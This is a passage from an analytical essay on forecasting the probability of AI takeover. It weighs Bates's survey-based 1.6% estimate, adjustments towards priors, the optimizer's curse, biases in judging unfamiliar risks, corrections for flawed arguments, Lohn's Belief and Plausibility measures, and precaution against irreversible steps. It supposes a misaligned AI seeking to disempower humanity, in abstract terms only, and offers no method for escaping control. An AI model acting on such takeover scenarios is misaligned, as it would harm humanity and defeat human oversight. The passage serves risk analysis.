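The same example shows when a rough estimate is good enough. The tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% are both above 0.1%, so the two groups could agree on the $10 billion rule despite disagreeing about the risk. If the rule cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and both groups would have reason to reject it. At $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the decision would depend on which group the government trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is most serious in that case, because neither group can show that its judgement deserves more weight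 than the other's.

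## Whether risk estimates should be lowered for uncertainty

Some critics see value in estimates of takeover risk but think forecasters should lower them because so much of the reasoning is uncertain. One name for the supposed error is "uncertainty bias", which has no settled meaning. It can mean that forecasters who multiply the probabilities of uncertain steps overlook how low the risk typically is. It can also mean that people take rough or selectively chosen estimates at face value instead of adjusting them towards a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate, or that people overrate unfamiliar dangers. Each claim justifies a lower estimate in some circumstances, but similar reasoning can also justify a higher one.

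### Typical risk and average risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Bates, puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6% if people build AGI. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy whose own central estimate was 15%.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's chain. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

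Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each step, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%. Low results are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is only 1.3% even if the sixth is certain.

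Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

| Probabilities of the two steps | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 25% | 1% |
| One 0.1 and the other 0.9 | 50% | 9% |
| Both 0.9 | 25% | 81% |

The median risk is 9%, and so is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values). But the expected risk is 0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% + 0.25 × 81% = 25%, which equals the product of the two average probabilities (0.5 × 0.5). If 100 planets faced these risks in these proportions, about 25 would suffer a catastrophe, so anyone who planned for nine would be badly unprepared.

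If the two steps are fully correlated, so that both probabilities are low or both are high, the risk is either 1% or 81%, and the average is 41%. The geometric mean is still 9%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore leaves the expected risk unchanged when they are independent and raises it when they rise and fall together. It lowers the expected risk only if a high probability for one step tends to go with a low probability for the other.

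Bates's results show the same pattern. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. The ordinary average of the 5,000 results is 9.65%. Bates also multiplied the ordinary averages of the six steps and got nearly the same figure, 9.74%. The earlier figure of 18.7% was higher because Bates used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers for each step. The estimate therefore fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because Bates changed how and when to average, not because uncertainty itself reduced the expected risk.

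Picking each step's estimate from a different person also removes any correlation between the steps. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then averaged the totals, the result was about 17.3%. Suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers lowers the expected total to 2.6% (0.545⁶). Shuffling makes sense if the two disagree about each step for unrelated reasons, but if they disagree because one of them thinks powerful AI is easy to control, shuffling combines their answers in ways that neither considers likely.

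Bates answers that the correlations in the survey were mostly weak, and that merging some of the steps did not remove the pattern. Bates also defends the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts, because an ordinary average treats forecasts of 1% and 0.01% as nearly the same. Supporters of the method cite tests in which it combined people's forecasts more accurately than the alternatives.

That defence is reasonable when the spread of answers comes from people's errors about a single question, but it fails when the spread reflects different possibilities that might be true. Suppose a coin lands heads either 1% or 49% of the time, and the two are equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%, so a bookmaker who used it to price bets on heads would lose money.

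Bates's better defence is that the average risk matters less than the range of possibilities. In a reply to a reader, Bates compares AI risk to a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that the chance is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and about 1% otherwise. Once the owner finds out who did it, they can either move out or stop worrying. For AI, the survey suggests that the most useful thing to find out is whether people could contain a system that was trying to disempower them. This is good advice whether the average risk is 1.6% or 20%, and Bates accepts that most safety measures that were good value before the essay would still be good value now.

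The method also leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. All 5,000 simulations assume that catastrophe requires the same six steps, and requiring every step tends to produce low estimates. Suppose someone gives that model an 80% chance of being right and accepts its 1.6% risk, but gives a 20% chance to a model with several separate routes to catastrophe and a 30% risk. The combined risk is 7.3%, mostly from the model the person considers less likely. Bates agreed that the structure needed its own analysis, and later built a version in which researchers might solve alignment before a catastrophe could happen. That change lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%, so allowing for other models can also reduce an estimate.

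### Moving estimates towards a prior

A forecaster might have a better reason to lower a high estimate if it is based on little evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this general argument about donations in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who choose whichever charity has the highest estimated benefit, however rough the estimate.

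His example is a website that ranks beers. At the time, it started every beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 ≈ 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored about 4.70. The imaginary reviews are a prior, and a beer's score moves from that prior toward the average of its real reviews as more come in.

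If the prior and the estimate's error both follow a bell curve, the best guess is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a value of 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best guess is 8. If it has a standard deviation of 1, the best guess is 5, and if it has a standard deviation of 10, the best guess is about 0.1.

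GiveWell uses this adjustment to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. If the claimed harm is X and the error in the claim is about as large, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This shrinks as X grows, so a wilder threat deserves less attention. The result depends on a prior that treats enormous values as almost impossible. It is also less relevant to AI takeover, because the dispute there is over the probability of takeover rather than the number of people at risk, which is about eight billion.

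A forecaster can adjust a risk estimate toward a prior by averaging their log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. An estimate of 20% has odds of 0.25, and a prior of 1% has odds of about 0.01. Giving their log-odds equal weight produces odds of √(0.25 × 0.01) = 0.05, or a probability of about 5%. With the same prior, the rule raises an estimate of 0.01% to about 0.1%, so a forecaster who uses it to lower alarming estimates must also accept it when it raises reassuring ones.

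The choice of prior also matters a lot. The table uses the 1% prior and two of Freitas-Groff's averages from past cases, 0.005% for known threats such as asteroids and 6.69% for the arrival of a much more intelligent species.

| Original estimate | With a prior of 0.005% | With a prior of 1% | With a prior of 6.69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35% | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.007% | 0.1% | 0.27% |

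An estimate of 20% can therefore end up at 0.35% or nearly 12%, depending on whether AI seems more like an asteroid or a new species. Equal weighting is also a choice. GiveWell admits that a prior is hard to justify formally, and mentions that the beer site's rankings changed dramatically when it used fewer imaginary reviews. Two people who disagree about takeover can both follow the rule and still disagree, because they start with different priors.

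A forecaster also has to avoid counting the prior twice. A reader's comment on *How much do you believe your results* describes estimates that already use the prior for whatever nobody has measured, and these need no further adjustment. Carlsmith's 5% is partly such an estimate, because he considered reasons for doubt at each step when choosing his probabilities. A critic who moves the total towards a prior therefore has to name something he left out.

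### Selection among estimates and arguments

Estimates need a larger correction when someone has picked them for being high. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose several options are worth exactly zero, and someone estimates the value of each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of three will be about 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten about 1.5. A person who always chooses the option with the highest estimate will usually find that it is worth less than estimated.

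For the same reason, someone who asks ten forecasters about takeover and quotes the most alarming one will probably exaggerate the risk, while quoting the calmest will probably understate it. The median answer in a survey avoids this bias.

Muehlhauser again recommends adjusting towards a prior. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) objects to treating this as a solution. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is even harder to solve. The criticism fits, because the correction requires knowing how large the errors are and how the true values vary, and people who know this much have little need of rough estimates. Without that knowledge, we can infer from the optimizer's curse that a selected estimate is probably too extreme, but not by how much.

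Arguments can be subject to a similar selection effect. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) says he is uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because people may be more likely to discover and spread arguments for doom than arguments against it.

Hearing more of the arguments on one side could change an estimate a lot. For example, there might be ten arguments that a takeover will happen, which should each multiply the odds by 1.5, and ten that it won't, which should each divide them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 5% and hears all twenty will end at 5%. But if a community finds and repeats eight of the arguments for a takeover happening and only two of those against, members who start at 5% will end at about 37%, even if they weigh every argument perfectly.

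Defenders of high estimates can answer that people who worry about AI have spent years looking for flaws in their own arguments, and that an argument is no weaker because a worried person thought of it. Both points are fair, but neither addresses arguments that nobody has looked for. Selection can also make estimates too low. Employees of a company that profits from AI may hear mostly reasons to carry on, and a government that wants to win an AI race may hear little about the dangers. Anyone who lowers an estimate to correct for selection should therefore say which arguments are missing and why.

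Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts. "Goal", for example, describes a chess program well but may describe a language model badly. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 80% and has five steps, each with a 90% chance that its concepts still fit. The chance that they fit at all five is 59%. If the risk is 10% when the argument fails, the overall risk is about 51%, which is substantially lower but still very high. Sempere regards the danger as important but objects to treating it as certain or nearly so.

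### How people judge unfamiliar dangers

Psychologists have found that people often judge risks by more than their frequency. In a 1970s study, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts on risk put it 20th. Slovic's later work found that how much people dread a hazard predicts their judgements of its risk better than how new or poorly understood it is. AI takeover is new and inspires dread, so this research gives some reason to expect people to overestimate its risk.

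Strong feelings can also make people insensitive to probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 that participants would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Detailed stories can distort judgement too, by making an event seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely a deadly flood was somewhere in North America, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any deadly flood in California would also be one in North America. A vivid scenario of an AI takeover could likewise raise readers' estimates of its probability.

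By contrast, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn about a gamble by trying it, instead of reading the odds, act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. This is partly because small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who samples an option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Many households in flood-prone areas don't buy insurance until after a flood. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and most of the more than one billion people who use AI come to no obvious harm, so everyday experience encourages them to underrate the risk.

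Nobody has measured which of these tendencies is stronger in judgements about AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, who mostly had other specialities. This suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause of high estimates, though worry may also lead people to become AI experts. Until someone measures the size and direction of the bias, it can't justify a particular discount.

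### Why doubt can raise a low estimate

*Modeling Low Probability, High Cost Events* (2009), a blog post, pairs a paper by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser on overestimating unlikely events with one that warns of the opposite mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

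P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance that the disaster happens. The second half of the formula alone then gives a chance of one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues give evidence that serious errors are common enough for this to matter. By one analysis, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, although a patient's life may depend on it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

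The same formula applies to proofs that superintelligence is impossible. Someone who is 90% confident in such a proof, and thinks the risk of takeover would be 20% if the proof failed, should estimate the risk as at least 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The figure could be higher, because even if the proof is sound, large numbers of human-level systems could still take over.

It helps to check separately whether an argument's theory is adequate, its model applies the theory properly and its calculations are correct. If each part has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier parts are, the whole argument has an 86% chance. Correct calculations aren't enough. For example, the steps in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues follow from one another, but Guerzhoy found that the proof does not represent human behaviour as it would need to.

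A second proof would lower the risk further if it could fail only for reasons unrelated to the first. If we have 90% confidence in each of two independent proofs, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the remaining risk falls from 2% to 0.2%. But the existing arguments for impossibility are not fully independent. Several assume that a machine must model or imitate human thought to match what people can do, and if that assumption is wrong, they could all fail together.

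An error in the argument doesn't always make a rare event more likely. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has entered a lottery. Someone might misunderstand how the lottery works, or it might be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so his chance of winning stays tiny. A sceptic could say that takeover is like Bob's ticket, one of many imaginable futures. The comparison is weak if many different goals would give a powerful AI a reason to seek control, because many of those futures would then lead to takeover. Whether they would is part of the dispute.

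The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of takeover at 95%, someone thinks the argument is 60% likely to be sound, and the risk is 20% if it fails, the total is 65%. Ord and colleagues expect the correction to moderate estimates to be negligible, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. That is true when a flaw is very unlikely, but arguments about AI are much less reliable than calculations in physics. Suppose Carlsmith's 5% rests on a model with a 50% chance of being wrong. If the risk is 1% when the model is wrong, the total is 3%. If it is 20%, the total is 12.5%. Whether the estimate should go up or down therefore depends on the risk if the model is wrong.

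Some doubts are hard to include in the formula. Häggström thinks the risk estimate should be lower because there may be moral truths that any superintelligence would obey, but is unsure whether ordinary probabilities apply to a claim about the nature of morality.

### Estimates that show what nobody knows

Since corrections can raise or lower an estimate, some writers prefer to describe the uncertainty rather than include it in a single number. In *What are the odds*, Grossi (2025) borrows economists' distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't, and applies it to the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. Someone with no idea whether each story will succeed might give each a 50% chance, which makes the chance that all four fail and humanity is destroyed 6.25%.

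Grossi points out that people may use AI to oversee other AI, and this works only if the overseer is aligned. Suppose half the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods. If alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of success, and the chance of destruction rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%. This is an increase of half, not roughly a third as Grossi says.

The correction applies only to someone who forgot the connection between alignment failing and oversight failing. Cappelen and colleagues define the 50% as the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so a careful forecaster would already have allowed for it. The calculation is more useful as a warning about treating ignorance as a 50% chance. When Grossi supposes there are four more survival stories nobody has thought of, and gives each a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. When he divides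 oversight into three kinds, two of which can't work after the earlier stories fail, the risk rises to 10.4%. Both figures are based on ignorance, but the second is nearly 27 times the first because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided.

Grossi also describes uncertainty about what an action will lead to. After a serious accident, governments might ban advanced AI research and cut its funding. If someone built a powerful system anyway, safety researchers might be less prepared to control it. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that could have produced safer reactors. A failed attempt at one survival story can therefore reduce the chance that a later one succeeds. Forecasters can include such effects by estimating later steps carefully, but only if they think of them.

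*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends measuring ignorance directly. Its main example is a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Someone who judges by the three visible sides would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. The "Belief" in a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The "Plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much is unknown.

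For AI, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. The table gives hypothetical answers that would match the probabilities from a study in which the estimates of a sceptical group and a concerned group differed by a factor of 250.

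| Group | Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, the two groups agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and how much anyone knows. Nobody asked the real groups for these figures, so their disagreement may have been quite different. But the table shows that a stated probability of 25% could be based on almost no evidence, and that readers couldn't tell this from the number alone.

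This approach has its own difficulties. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe. If they regard the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they regard the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules an analyst uses to combine the estimates. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can change the results, that some results are paradoxical, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". He therefore suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

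### Precaution or restraint

A policymaker who receives such answers still has to decide whether to act. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.1%. The concerned group in Lohn's example has a Belief below that threshold and a Plausibility far above it, so the measure looks unnecessary if the policymaker goes by Belief and essential if they go by Plausibility. Lohn thinks high Plausibility might lead governments to act more aggressively, so measuring ignorance honestly won't necessarily reduce concern about the risk.

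*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for precaution by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against the launch, although they had no large statistical trials to support their warning. The paper argues that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. It also responds to the charge of Pascal's mugging, which is the objection that a tiny chance of an enormous harm should not dictate decisions, by noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

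Very low probabilities can still matter when the stakes are this high. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines how improbable a catastrophe must be to justify an experiment that might cause it, and argues that the upper limits physicists put on the risk from a particle collider at Brookhaven were not small by ordinary standards, given the stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which few regulators would accept from any other experiment.

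GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* holds that an action deserves less confidence when its estimated value rests on uncertain arguments, even if someone has already adjusted the estimate. That is a good reason for a government to hesitate over a costly ban, and an equally good reason for a company to hesitate before building a superintelligence, because the belief that the company could control one is also uncertain. The principle supports caution about any large step, so it can't settle whether regulating AI or building it needs the stronger justification.

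Whether people could undo a mistake is a better guide. A government can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody could reverse a permanent takeover. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from going ahead is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. Suppose also that two years of research would reveal which figure is right. If developers wait for the research and go ahead only when the risk is 1%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 0.5%. If everyone already knew that the risk was exactly 25%, the research would reveal nothing and waiting for it would bring no such benefit. In this case, uncertainty is a reason to learn more before taking an irreversible step.

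Waiting also has drawbacks. It could delay medical treatments that AI would have helped to find, and it protects people less if a rival goes ahead. The research might also fail to show which risk estimate is correct. Governments can limit these drawbacks by starting with measures that are worthwhile whether the risk is 0.5% or 20%, such as independent testing and better defences against cyberattacks. A long halt to AI development is harder to justify, because its value depends much more on how high the risk is and on whether other countries would join.
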